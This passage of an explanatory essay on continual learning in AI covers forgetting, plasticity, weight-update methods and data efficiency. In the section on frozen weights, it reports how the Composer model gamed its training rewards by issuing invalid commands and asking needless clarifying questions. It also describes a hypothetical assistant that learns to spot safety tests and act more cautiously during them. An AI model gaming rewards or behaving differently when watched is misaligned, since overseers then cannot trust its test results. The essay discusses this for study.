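The arithmetic from von Oswald and colleagues' construction supports Byrnes. If each layer takes one gradient step, a 61-layer model such as DeepSeek-V4 can take about 61 steps before it has to produce an output. In a standard transformer, a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only through that output, and a move in Breakout, which is one of four actions, carries at most 2 bits. A million moves at one token each would also fill a million-token window, even without any images of the screen. A model that reasons in text can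 pass much more information back to itself than a move in Breakout contains. Byrnes thinks that even 10,000 rounds of such reasoning wouldn't change the conclusion, but this is a judgement that doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

The transformer also doesn't have to copy the learner's updates if it can get equally good results another way. In Breakout it can play better and better because its weights already contain expert play, so the argument applies only to material that is new to the imitator. Byrnes expects a language model to imitate a man called Joe well, both as he is today and after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics covered in many textbooks. But he doesn't expect it to imitate learning well enough to follow someone who spends years building a field that no textbook covers.

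### The sealed data centre

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has described powerful future AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes takes this literally and imagines sealing the data centre for 100 years, with a virtual world for its inhabitants and no new information from outside. Human geniuses would produce new sciences and schools of philosophy, each building on the last. Byrnes doubts that language models with frozen weights would do the same, though he thinks future models might keep up with the humans over a single minute.

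Byrnes gives a smaller version that is easier to test, in which someone puts a huge textbook on an entirely unfamiliar science into a model's context and asks the model to criticise and extend the field. He is certain that the model would fail.

Nobody has run either version, so neither is evidence by itself. Frozen models can find things that are not in their training data, as their recent results in mathematics show, but those results build on concepts the models had already learned in training. The sealed data centre concerns a case where each new idea depends on hundreds of others that are also new. It also matters whether the inhabitants may train new models on their own discoveries, because weights would then be changing again. Byrnes would count that as real continual learning, but attribute it to the training program rather than the frozen imitators.

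### Notes as a form of learning

One objection is that a system has learned something if it records new facts and uses them later, wherever it stores them. Its database could in principle hold a thousand textbooks' worth of new knowledge. Human science partly works this way too, since most scientific knowledge is in libraries and not in any one person's head.

This objection holds for facts. An assistant with a good note about Heron will follow the Friday rule as reliably as one that has the rule in its weights, and correcting the note is much easier than correcting the weights. Notes can also hold procedures and working programs, but they are less useful for skills that are hard to put into words. According to GeekPark, Mind Lab, a Chinese company that trains such models, believes that having information in the context is different from mastering the pattern behind it, and that stored memories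 start to conflict as they accumulate. Mind Lab would keep facts in notes and put stable, recurring behaviour into weights.

The comparison with libraries also leaves out how reading changes the reader. A student who works through a physics textbook changes many synapses, and can then understand a harder book that would have made no sense before. A frozen model's weights stay the same however many notes it reads. Byrnes makes a similar point that no set of notes could replace, for a 15-year-old, 20 years of becoming an expert.

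### Whether longer contexts would be enough

Amodei has suggested that longer context windows might provide much of what people want from continual learning. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains the argument in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, though he disagrees with it. Employers often say that new staff take six months to become useful, and if those six months fitted into a context window, a model could learn the job without any change to its weights.

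Six months is about 1,000 working hours. A new employee who heard or read 200 words a minute for all of them would take in 12 million words, or 24 million tokens at two per word, which is 24 times DeepSeek-V4's context window. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, the keys and values for 128,000 tokens take up 17 GB. For 24 million tokens they would take up about 3.2 TB, enough to fill the memory of 40 H100s for one employee. Newer designs compress the keys and values heavily, and much of what people hear at work isn't worth keeping, so the obstacle is cost, which could well shrink.

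Using such a long context well is a separate problem. Amodei told Patel that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when it has to work with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks doesn't fully carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. He also argues that people learn by compressing what they experience rather than storing an ever-longer record, and that this compression helps them generalise.

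Long contexts are probably enough for work that resembles the training data and lasts hours or days, and with good notes they may be enough for much longer projects. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in the publication Transformer, expects that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The sealed data centre is the hard case for this view, because a longer context window lets the model read more without giving it any new ability to understand what it reads.

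### Algorithm distillation

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin et al., 2022) is the most direct challenge to Byrnes's argument, because it reports an experiment that did roughly what he says can't work. Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer on the learning histories of reinforcement-learning programs, from their first attempts to skilled performance. They then froze its weights and gave it new tasks. Its rewards rose from one attempt to the next, and it needed fewer attempts to improve than the programs it had learned from.

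So a frozen transformer can imitate at least some learning, but the tasks were narrow. In one, the player has to find an invisible goal in a 9-by-9 grid, and only the goal's position changes from task to task. In a new task, the transformer only has to learn which of the 81 squares is the goal, which is log₂(81), or 6.3 bits. It can search the grid until it gets the reward, then go straight to that square next time. By contrast, a deep Q-network that starts Breakout from random weights has to learn what a ball and a paddle look like, and it stores the result in hundreds of thousands of weights.

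Byrnes is cautious about what the experiment shows. It refutes the broad claim that frozen weights can't imitate any learning process, but it provides little evidence about whether they can imitate a learner that has to form new concepts. A better test would be to train a transformer on learning histories from hundreds of different games, freeze its weights, and see whether it kept improving for a million moves at a game unlike any of them.

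### What developers gain by freezing weights

A frozen model is much easier to test than a person. Testers can put it in the same situation a thousand times, or change one word and try again, and no attempt affects the next. Apart from small rounding differences, they can reproduce an answer exactly by fixing the random numbers used to pick tokens. If 3,000 representative tests produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such inputs is below one in a thousand. That figure still applies next month if the inputs remain similar, because the weights will be the same.

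The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) argues that current safety testing depends on fixed weights. Testers evaluate a model after its weights are frozen, so people use the same model that was tested. If the weights kept changing after release, the test results would no longer describe the model in use.

The article imagines a coding assistant that passes its tests and then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, so it gets better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses a request, and most have a legitimate reason, so it gradually refuses less. It might also learn to recognise formal tests by their style and behave more cautiously during them. Nobody attacked it or intended these changes. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist and co-founder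 of Noeri, made the same basic point at Davos in January, warning that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for models that keep learning.

These scenarios are hypothetical, but Composer provides a mild real example. Its training at first ignored any attempt that included an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking users more and more clarifying questions, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed both problems and corrected the rewards.

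Composer also suggests that testing every new version could answer the Oxford argument. That works if the tests are automatic and take less than a few hours. It would be much harder when experts have to question a model at length to test whether it can help make biological weapons. The Oxford article adds that the model could learn from constant testing and get better at passing tests instead of becoming safer. Its proposals include limits on how far a model may drift before it needs a new evaluation, logs of what it has learned, and separate, unchanging parts for safety behaviour.

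How quickly a test result goes out of date depends on how much the system learns. Byrnes has said that if an AI learns continuously, as brains do, reading the morning newspaper is enough to call earlier experiments into question. However, most people behave much the same after reading a newspaper, and someone who had observed them closely for a year could still predict their behavior fairly well. Byrnes agrees, but thinks the right comparison is how a person's values can change over several years in a new career.

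A model with frozen weights can still act differently after testing, because p depends on c as well as on W. An assistant with a year of notes has a different context from the one the testers saw, and a misleading note could make it break a rule that it followed in every test. An advantage of notes is that people can read them and delete the bad one. If the model has learned the same thing in its weights, the developer can go back to an earlier version, but that also removes everything else the model has learned since.

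## Learning continually without losing what was learned

Freezing a model's weights preserves what it has learned. Training it further on something new can sharply reduce its earlier abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks over 35 years ago, according to Transformer, and two weights are enough to produce it.

### Forgetting with two weights

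Suppose a network computes

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and has to learn two tasks. In task A, the inputs are (1, 1) and the target is 1. In task B, the inputs are (1, 0) and the target is 0. Both weights start at 0. Training on A raises them equally, because both inputs are 1, and stops at (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 1. Training then switches to B. The second input is now 0, so w₂ doesn't affect the output and its gradient is zero. Only w₁ changes, and it falls to 0. The network now solves B, but its output for A has dropped to 0.5.

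Weights of (0, 1) solve both tasks, so the network is large enough to learn both. Training on B stops at (0, 0.5) because B's error is already zero there and B's loss has no term for A. Alternating between the tasks brings the weights closer to (0, 1). A second round of A and then B gives (0, 0.75), and a third gives (0, 0.875). The error on A halves with each round, so after ten rounds the output for A is 0.999.

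### Protecting old knowledge during training

Mixing old examples with new ones, as in those ten rounds, is a form of replay. It works well, but developers have to store the old data and keep training on it. IBM describes two other families of methods: one limits changes to important weights, and the other adds new capacity.

The best-known way to limit changes is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered in earlier tasks. In the example, both weights matter equally for A, so the penalty pulls each of them back towards 0.5. If the penalty is as strong as B's loss, training on B ends at (0.25, 0.5). The output is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, so the network gets both wrong. The penalty applies to each weight separately, and nothing pushes w₂ up as w₁ falls.

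Some methods allow only weight changes that leave the old outputs unchanged. For A, this means raising w₂ by exactly as much as w₁ falls, which moves the weights straight from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1). But protecting both A and B from then on would leave no way to change the weights for a third task. A large network has far more room for such changes, though every protected task uses some of it up. Adding new weights for each task avoids this, but the program then has to determine which set to use.

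Continual learning is already useful in narrower systems than language models. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested it on five years of maintenance data from Bosch, during which 25 product configurations entered production. The machines generate too much sensor data for a factory to store it all and retrain on it repeatedly. Continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary retraining on new data or a separate model for each configuration.

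### Fast and slow learning in the brain

People learn one thing after another and keep most of what they knew. The most influential explanation is the theory of complementary learning systems, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995. In this theory, the cortex learns slowly and uses many of the same neurons for related things, which helps it generalise. The hippocampus stores single experiences quickly and uses a different small group of neurons for each. If every memory activates a random 1% of neurons, any two memories share on average only 1% of their neurons, so storing a new memory changes few of the synapses that store an old one. The hippocampus then reactivates each memory many times, mixed with others, and the cortex gradually learns it.

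McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly illustrated the need to mix new examples with old ones using a simulated network that had learned some facts about birds and fish. It then had to learn about penguins, which are birds that swim but can't fly. Training on penguins alone was quick but damaged what the network had learned about the other animals. Training on penguins mixed with the other animals took longer but did very little damage.

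There is good evidence that the hippocampus replays experiences. During sleep and rest, it produces ripples, brief bursts of fast activity in which place cells often fire in the same order as on a recent run, but much faster. In an experiment published in 2009, Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues trained rats to find food in three of a maze's eight arms. While the rats slept or rested after each session, a computer detected ripples and, in some of them, cut the ripples short with electrical pulses. Control rats got the same pulses slightly later, outside the ripples. The rats with interrupted ripples learned the maze less well than the controls.

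The experiment makes it very likely that ripples help rats retain what they have just learned. It doesn't test whether replay also protects older memories in the cortex, which is the part of the theory that concerns catastrophic forgetting.

The brain also learns at many speeds, rather than through just one fast system and one slow one. The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen (2026) points out in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that memory for single events and change at synapses both work over a very wide range of timescales. A mixture of speeds could help reduce forgetting. Suppose each experience adds 1 to a fast part of a synapse's strength, which fades within a day, and 5% of that passes into a slow part that lasts. One odd experience affects behaviour the same day but leaves only 0.05 behind, while twenty similar experiences leave 1.

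### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also have the opposite problem, called loss of plasticity, in which earlier training makes later learning harder. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long sequences of tasks. In one sequence, a network learned to tell two kinds of ImageNet pictures apart, then two other kinds, and so on. It reached 89% accuracy on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers.

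One cause is that units can stop learning. For example, a unit that replaces negative sums with zero will always output zero if training pushes its weights so far that the sum is negative for every input. A small change in its weights then makes no difference to the output, so backpropagation gives those weights a gradient of zero and the unit can't recover unless its inputs change. As this happens to more units, the network has fewer left that can learn.

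Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly gives a small fraction of the least-used units new random weights. They found that only methods that kept adding variety like this maintained plasticity indefinitely, and concluded that gradient descent alone isn't enough. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* describes a more selective method, which resets a unit when its activity has collapsed. *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues, 2026) compared resetting whole units with resetting individual weights. Resetting weights worked better in small networks and in networks with layer normalisation, which transformers also use.

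Richard Sutton, who worked on both the 2024 and 2026 papers, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The experiments support a much weaker claim, because resetting unused units keeps a network able to learn but doesn't stop new training from overwriting the units still in use.

### How serious these problems are in large models

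Lampinen argues that continual learning research focused on what turned out to be the wrong problems. Researchers mostly studied small networks on many tasks, and scale and pretraining have since greatly reduced both forgetting and loss of plasticity. Language models are trained in stages on very different data, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the previous one.

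Part of the reason is that different tasks overlap less in a large network. The cosine of the angle between two directions of change measures their overlap, and for tasks A and B it is 0.71. For two random directions among 10,000 weights it is typically about 0.01, so a step in one direction hardly affects the other. Real tasks aren't random, and related ones overlap much more, but Lampinen cites evidence that in wider networks the gradients of different tasks overlap less and the networks forget less. Pretrained models also forget less than models trained from scratch, and this advantage grows with model size.

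Lampinen adds that a network has often forgotten less than its performance suggests. It may do badly on an old task while its earlier layers still hold the necessary information, so retraining only the output layer restores much of the ability. This happens even in the example, where training on B leaves the weights at (0, 0.5) and the outputs at 0.5 for A and 0 for B. Doubling the output corrects A and leaves B right. Normalisation and weight decay (steadily shrinking the weights) considerably reduce loss of plasticity, and some researchers think that the loss comes partly from the abrupt switches between tasks in experiments.

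Developers who update models frequently still have trouble with forgetting. Patel (2026) discussed this in September with John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, who all work at AI companies, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to 张's summary, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill said that models start to lose general abilities after several hundred small updates for a single company or task, whether they learn from worked examples or by distillation. Reinforcement learning changes the weights very little, so it preserves those abilities better but adds little new knowledge. Millidge said that a model under indefinite further training eventually stops improving, which is why developers still train new base models.

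Both accounts can be correct because standard training has a few long stages, most of them with varied data, whereas O'Neill describes hundreds of narrow updates in a row. Lampinen argues from the success of standard training, which is therefore weak evidence about a model that learns from one customer every day. Transformer also reports some evidence that larger language models forget more, so the benefit of scale may depend on what the model is trained on next.

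### Building new knowledge on old

Lampinen considers cumulative learning the largest remaining gap between people and language models. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may then understand some of the earlier ones better. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, but they can't necessarily learn an entirely new field as efficiently or reliably as that training would suggest.

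A related problem is that a model's context and weights are sharply separated, and there is no general method for keeping what the model learns in its context after that context ends. Notes and retrieval help, as does training the model on its own conclusions, but a context can hold only a limited number of notes, and nobody can retrain a model on every conversation.

Lampinen sees two possibilities. Combining the existing techniques may be enough once updating weights often takes little compute, perhaps with separate updates for each user. Or AI systems may need several kinds of learning that work together at every timescale, as in the brain, with no fixed line between the present context and everything before it.

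### Weights that change at different speeds

Google's Nested Learning follows the second approach. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, describe an ordinary transformer as having only two speeds. Attention takes account of every new token at once, while the feed-forward weights never change after training. Their model, Hope, fills the gap with a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different rates. After every C tokens, a block changes its weights by

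Δθ = −η × (sum of the gradients for those C tokens)

where θ stands for the block's weights and η is the step size. If three blocks have a C of 512, 2,048 and 8,192, then 8,192 tokens of text change the first block 16 times, the second 4 times and the third once. When new text overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block may still hold it. Hope also has a small memory that learns how to change itself as it reads.

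To test for forgetting, Behrouz and colleagues had models learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with few speakers. An ordinary model that learned one language after the other from its context lost nearly everything it had gained. Hope with three extra levels of memory did almost as well as the ordinary model had when learning each language separately.

They also trained versions with 1.3 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Hope averaged 58.0% on common-sense tests, compared with 53.4% for a transformer and 56.8% for Titans, an earlier Google design. Most of the improvement over the transformer doesn't seem to come from the blocks with different speeds, because Hope still scored 57.3% without them. The transformer was better at finding facts in its context, scoring 67.3% on one such test compared with 41.9% for Hope.

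The design's resemblance to the brain is limited. Behrouz and colleagues took their idea from the different frequencies of brain waves and from the way memories stabilise soon after learning. They left out replay during sleep, which they consider at least as important. In one version of the design, the faster blocks also return to their starting values when a context ends, losing whatever they learned unless a slower block has learned it too.

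Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning isn't a breakthrough and probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less". His main objection is that people still have to supply neatly prepared data, whereas a person decides what to learn from whatever happens. Behrouz also doubted that Nested Learning would be enough.

### Turning a document into weights

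Doc-to-LoRA, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, moves information from the context into weights and leaves the original weights alone. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small correction to a frozen table of weights W:

W′ = W + αBA

B and A are narrow tables, and α sets the strength of the correction. If W is 4,000 by 4,000, it has 16 million weights. With a width, or rank, of 8, B and A together have 64,000.

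The usual way to put a document into such a correction is context distillation. The model answers questions with the document in its context, and training then adjusts B and A until it gives the same answers without the document. This takes a new training run for every document. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second network, with 309 million weights, to produce B and A directly from any document. The method splits long documents into chunks, and each chunk adds its own rows and columns to the correction, so longer documents get larger corrections.

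The test used a Google model with about 2 billion weights and questions that require combining facts from several passages. Scores are relative to the same model's score with the document in its context.

| Method | Relative score | Time per document | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 90.1% | 40 s | 7.8 GB |
| Doc-to-LoRA, all layers at once | 85.7% | 0.2 s | 11.5 GB |
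| Doc-to-LoRA, one layer at a time | 84.4% | 0.6 s | 3.8 GB |
| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 74.5% | 465 s | 59.9 GB |
| Distillation on 5 generated questions | 70.4% | 73 s | 79.4 GB |

The first row isn't practical, because nobody knows the question in advance. Distillation would probably overtake Doc-to-LoRA with hundreds or thousands of generated questions, but it would take much longer. In a simpler test, Doc-to-LoRA had to store a four-digit number hidden in irrelevant text. It had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens and still worked almost perfectly at 40,000 tokens, five times the model's context window.

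In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) applied the idea in October to the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, which has 284 billion weights, about 20 times as many as the largest model in earlier work. Most of their document-reading network is the same for every language model, so they could train it first on small models, which takes less compute. With a correction made from a document of up to 4,096 tokens, the DeepSeek model predicted 84.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 63.4% without it. This test is easier than answering questions because the model is given the correct preceding tokens before each prediction.

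Doc-to-LoRA resembles the hippocampus in that it stores something after one reading and barely disturbs older knowledge, but it lacks a counterpart to slow learning in the cortex. Each document produces a separate correction, and nothing gradually combines these corrections into a better general understanding. The startup Engram hopes to go further and write a whole team's knowledge into a model's weights, as Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes.

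### Training prompts and weights together

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ICML conference, describes a method that divides learning between a model's weights and its prompts. The paper calls the prompts "fast weights", although they are ordinary text. Before each round of six weight updates, the model attempts a batch of problems. A second language model reads the attempts, including any error messages, and rewrites the prompts. The program keeps four or eight prompts that do well on different problems, and reinforcement learning then updates the weights while the model uses these prompts. Advice that only helps with the current task can stay in the prompts, so the weights have to change less.

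Tiwari and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning alone, mainly on Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Their method reached the same best score in a third of the steps on two tasks, predicting what a program will output and checking claims against several documents. In mathematics, reinforcement learning alone needed 1.4 times as many steps. At equal scores, their method had moved the model's probabilities up to 70% less from those of the original.

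They then tested what the model could still learn. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model was trained further on checking claims, and its accuracy fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there. A model that had learned mathematics with the combined method learned the new task about as well as one with no earlier training. When the first task was physics, the difference was much smaller, 19.9% against 24.2%. So loss of plasticity can still be severe in a pretrained model of this size, which limits Lampinen's argument, but how severe it is depends heavily on what the model learned first.

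In a test closer to continual learning, the task changed every 200 steps, from checking claims to predicting program outputs and then to physics. In the second stage, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy by 2.6 points, while the combined method raised it by 21.3 points, to 39.8%.

The prompts helped little in mathematics, where almost all of the improvement, from 20.0% to 47.2%, came from changes to the weights. The experiments also took place during training, with prepared problems and automatic rewards, which few users provide. But the method is a practical way to reduce the problem Lampinen describes, since what a model learns in its context affects how its weights change, and vice versa.

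### Forecasts for 2026

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, called it a huge bottleneck and expected that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as people do. In a December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel added that AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning. Patel wrote that this would be real progress, but that reaching the human level could take another five to ten years.

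With less than four weeks of 2026 left, Patel's forecast looks much better than Douglas's. Developers still freeze general-purpose models before release, and even Cursor's frequently updated Composer is frozen while people use it. Douglas was partly right only if better notes and longer contexts count as a solution. *When Memories Get Good* predicted that these would make a modest kind of continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

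Patel was less convincing about how much this matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that language models would have a transformational impact even if they never learned continually. Lampinen notes that models have reached new insights even though a mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than they do.

Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill expect the time between new model versions to shrink from three months to a week, then a day and eventually an hour, at which point they would consider continual learning solved. Hourly updates would add up to more than 300 in two weeks, about the number at which O'Neill says narrow updates begin to damage general abilities. Frequent releases will therefore work only if developers can also prevent this forgetting.

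## Learning through a body and from less data

Even a model that updated its weights every hour would learn only from data that its developers had selected and prepared. Embodied learning, meaning learning through a body, adds to such passive data by letting the learner choose its next observation, as a child does when deciding what to look at, touch or ask about. The learner also sees what its own actions do and has bodily needs that make some outcomes matter.

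Choosing what to observe can save a lot of data. Suppose a child wants to know how far a block can stick out over the edge of a table before it falls. If the child always tries the point halfway between the furthest position that held and the nearest one that didn't, ten tries narrow the range of possible answers about 1,000-fold. Someone who watches another person place blocks at random positions would need to see about 2,000 of them for an equally precise answer. The child also learns that pushing the block made it fall, whereas an observer can find it hard to tell causes from coincidences. The result can also matter to the child directly, because a falling block can hurt.

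### Observation, action and control

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, divide learning into two systems and a controller. System A learns from observation. It adjusts its parameters θ to reduce the average of

L(f(input; θ), target)

where L is the error of a prediction, and the input and target come from the same observation, such as the start of a sentence and its next word. System B learns from action. It adjusts its policy, the rule by which it selects actions, to increase the expected value of

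r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one moment and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps from now counts as 0.73. System M, the controller, monitors signals such as prediction error, pain or another person's gaze. It then determines which data each system receives and whether the system learns from them.

An infant learning to speak needs all three systems. Infants turn towards faces and voices from birth, which in this framework is System M selecting data. System A learns from the speech they hear. Newborns can distinguish sounds from many languages, but between 6 and 12 months they get better at distinguishing the sounds of their own language and worse at others. Listening doesn't teach them how to move their tongues, so they use System B to try out sounds and learn from the results. Early babbling doesn't much resemble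 the speech around the infant, and even infants with hearing loss babble. When a parent looks at the infant and says "ball", System M could switch the infant from babbling to listening, then to attempting the word with System B while System A compares the attempt with what the parent said.

Infants also help produce the data they learn from. *Burstiness and interpersonal foraging between human infants and caregivers* (2025) found that adults' replies make infants more likely to vocalise again, and that infants' vocalisations in turn prompt adults to speak.

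Language models have counterparts to System A in pretraining and to System B in reinforcement learning, but engineers do the work of System M, the controller. They select the data and decide when one stage ends and the next begins. Dupoux and colleagues want to build the controller into the machine and use simulated evolution to find a good one. An outer loop would adjust each learner's controller and starting state according to how well the learner did over a whole simulated life. This would take millions of simulated lives, because each one gives the outer loop only one data point.

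The framework is a blueprint, and some parts of it have more support than the whole. Several game-playing programs already combine learned prediction with learned action. The claim that evolution fixes the controller is more doubtful, since people learn new ways of learning at school. Dupoux and colleagues reply that a fixed controller could still support learning from teachers, but nobody has built such a controller.

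### How many words a child hears

Estimates of how much language children hear vary widely. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimates 100,000 to a million words a month, or 6 to 60 million by age five. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses 13,000 words a day, or 19 million in four years. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) estimate about 50 million by age five. Even a 20-year-old who reads a lot has probably heard and read no more than about 400 million words.

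The recent language model described in the technical report *Motif 3* (2026) was pretrained on 12.5 trillion tokens. At two tokens per word, that is about 125,000 times as many words as a child hears by age five. Someone who heard 30,000 words a day, the rate assumed in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025), would need 570,000 years to hear as many words as the model was trained on.

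The ratio exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because the model also learns programming, law and far more facts than any five-year-old knows. Children also get information beyond the words themselves, since a child who hears "ball" often has one in view. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cautions that people encounter language in a rich setting, while a model receives only the text.

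Much of what a child hears may also be speech between other people. *Cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences* cites estimates that adults speak directly to Tsimane' children in Bolivia for as little as half a minute an hour. At 200 words a minute and 12 waking hours a day, adults would address only about 2 million words to a child in five years.

### Whether vision and evolution count as data

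The data gap between children and language models can disappear when raw sensory data is counted. If the eyes sent the brain a megabyte per second, a child would receive 58 TB in 16,000 waking hours, roughly the first four years of life. Motif 3's training text is about 50 TB at four bytes per token.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative essay about why brains need so little data, objects that most of this visual input is redundant. A child who looks at the same wall for a minute learns little from the last 50 seconds. The essay adds that an image can usually be represented by a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Even if every waking second brought a new image worth 500 tokens, the total after four years would be 29 billion tokens, which is hundreds of times the number of words the child hears but less than 1/400 of the tokens Motif 3 used. Counting vision therefore narrows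 the gap considerably but does not close it.

It is less clear how much vision helps with learning language. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, limits training data to 100 million words because children hear fewer than that by age 13, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). One part of it adds pictures. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the best model trained with pictures averaged 55.8 on language tasks, compared with 63.0 for the best text-only model. But half the words in the picture models' standard training set were captions, which are a poor substitute for talking with someone about things in view.

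Evolution gives children a head start, but not one much like pretraining. The human genome's roughly 3 billion base pairs can hold at most 750 MB. Olin-Ammentorp's lower estimate of the brain's storage is 59 TB, nearly 80,000 times as much, so the genome can't store the strength of each synapse the way a file stores a model's weights. It also can't supply a vocabulary, since an infant can learn whichever language the people nearby speak.

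Evolution resembles the search for a good design, including innate rewards. Dupoux and colleagues point out that researchers and engineers do this search for AI. If evolution is counted as part of what a child needs to learn, the decades of experiments that led to the transformer should be counted for a model.

### Models trained on a child's share of words

Small models can learn a lot of grammar from about as many words as a child hears. A common test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Bazin and colleagues report that the best model they reviewed scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% on 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%.

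Most of the models had some help from repeated training on the same text. Ten passes over 100 million words amount to a billion words of training. Their text also included sources such as Wikipedia, although this wasn't clearly better or worse training data than speech to children. In one comparison, models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children got the same score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text.

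The models failed more clearly at learning from examples in the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues found that 100 million words were too few for models to develop this ability reliably. They cite evidence that induction heads, which copy earlier patterns, appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Children, by contrast, can learn the rules of a new board game from a short explanation.

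Children also get more from each word as they grow older. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children could say in English, Norwegian or Japanese. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow in proportion to

(age)^κ

A κ of 1 means each month of hearing speech counts equally, and a higher κ means later months count for more. Frank's estimates for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. If a child has a 50% chance of using a word at 20 months, a κ of 1 gives a 52% chance at 22 months, while a κ of 10.6 gives 73%.

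Frank then trained small transformers on up to 24 million words from a collection of speech to children. The models' κ was about 1, with no sign of the acceleration seen in children. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo. Part of this acceleration may come from better control of the mouth, because the reports count the words children say, not the words they understand. But Frank also suggests that children process speech faster as they mature and use the words they know to work out new ones.

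### Why children might need less data

The oldest explanation for how children learn language from so little data is innate structure. Noam Chomsky argued that the speech children hear fits too many possible grammars for them to find the right one without built-in constraints. To turn "The boy who is tall is happy" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", which belongs to the main clause, to the front. Moving the first "is" would be a simpler rule, and it works for "The boy is happy". Models trained on child-sized corpora barely beat chance on tests of this kind. Bazin and colleagues conclude that language models haven't refuted Chomsky's argument, but their failures don't prove it either. Children may instead have a more general preference for grouping things into larger units, or may rely on what the speaker means.

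Some evidence suggests that actively choosing data helps learning. Infants attend most to visual sequences that are neither very simple nor very complex. In the BabyLM Challenge, putting easy text before hard text didn't consistently help, but methods that adapted to what was difficult for the model did better. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track concentrated training on words that the model still predicted badly.

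On the other hand, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that children will watch the same video hundreds of times and often explore a new game almost at random, which is far from the efficient search in the block example. Conversation with a teacher hasn't yet helped models much either. The winning interactive entry in 2025 wrote stories for a larger model to grade and averaged 54.4 on language tasks, well below the 63.0 of the best text-only model. But this is only weak evidence against active choice, because the model didn't choose what to observe.

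A better learning rule could also explain the gap in data, but this is hard to test because nobody knows what rule the brain uses. Prospective configuration, an alternative to backpropagation, learned better from few examples in small networks, but no alternative has been shown to reduce the data needed by anywhere near 100,000-fold.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* favours network size as the explanation for how people learn from less data. Larger models reduce their error more per token, and a brain with 10^14 synapses has about 2 million for every word a child hears by age five. A typical text-only model in the BabyLM Challenge has about one weight per word. The essay proposes training a model with trillions of weights on a small, varied dataset in unusually large steps. According to the essay, the model would do badly for most of training and then start to generalise well. This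 would be a useful experiment, but a large network with little data may simply memorise the data. Most of the brain's synapses also do things other than language.

These explanations can all be partly right. If their effects multiply, four advantages of about 18-fold each would produce a 100,000-fold difference.

### Whether a body is necessary

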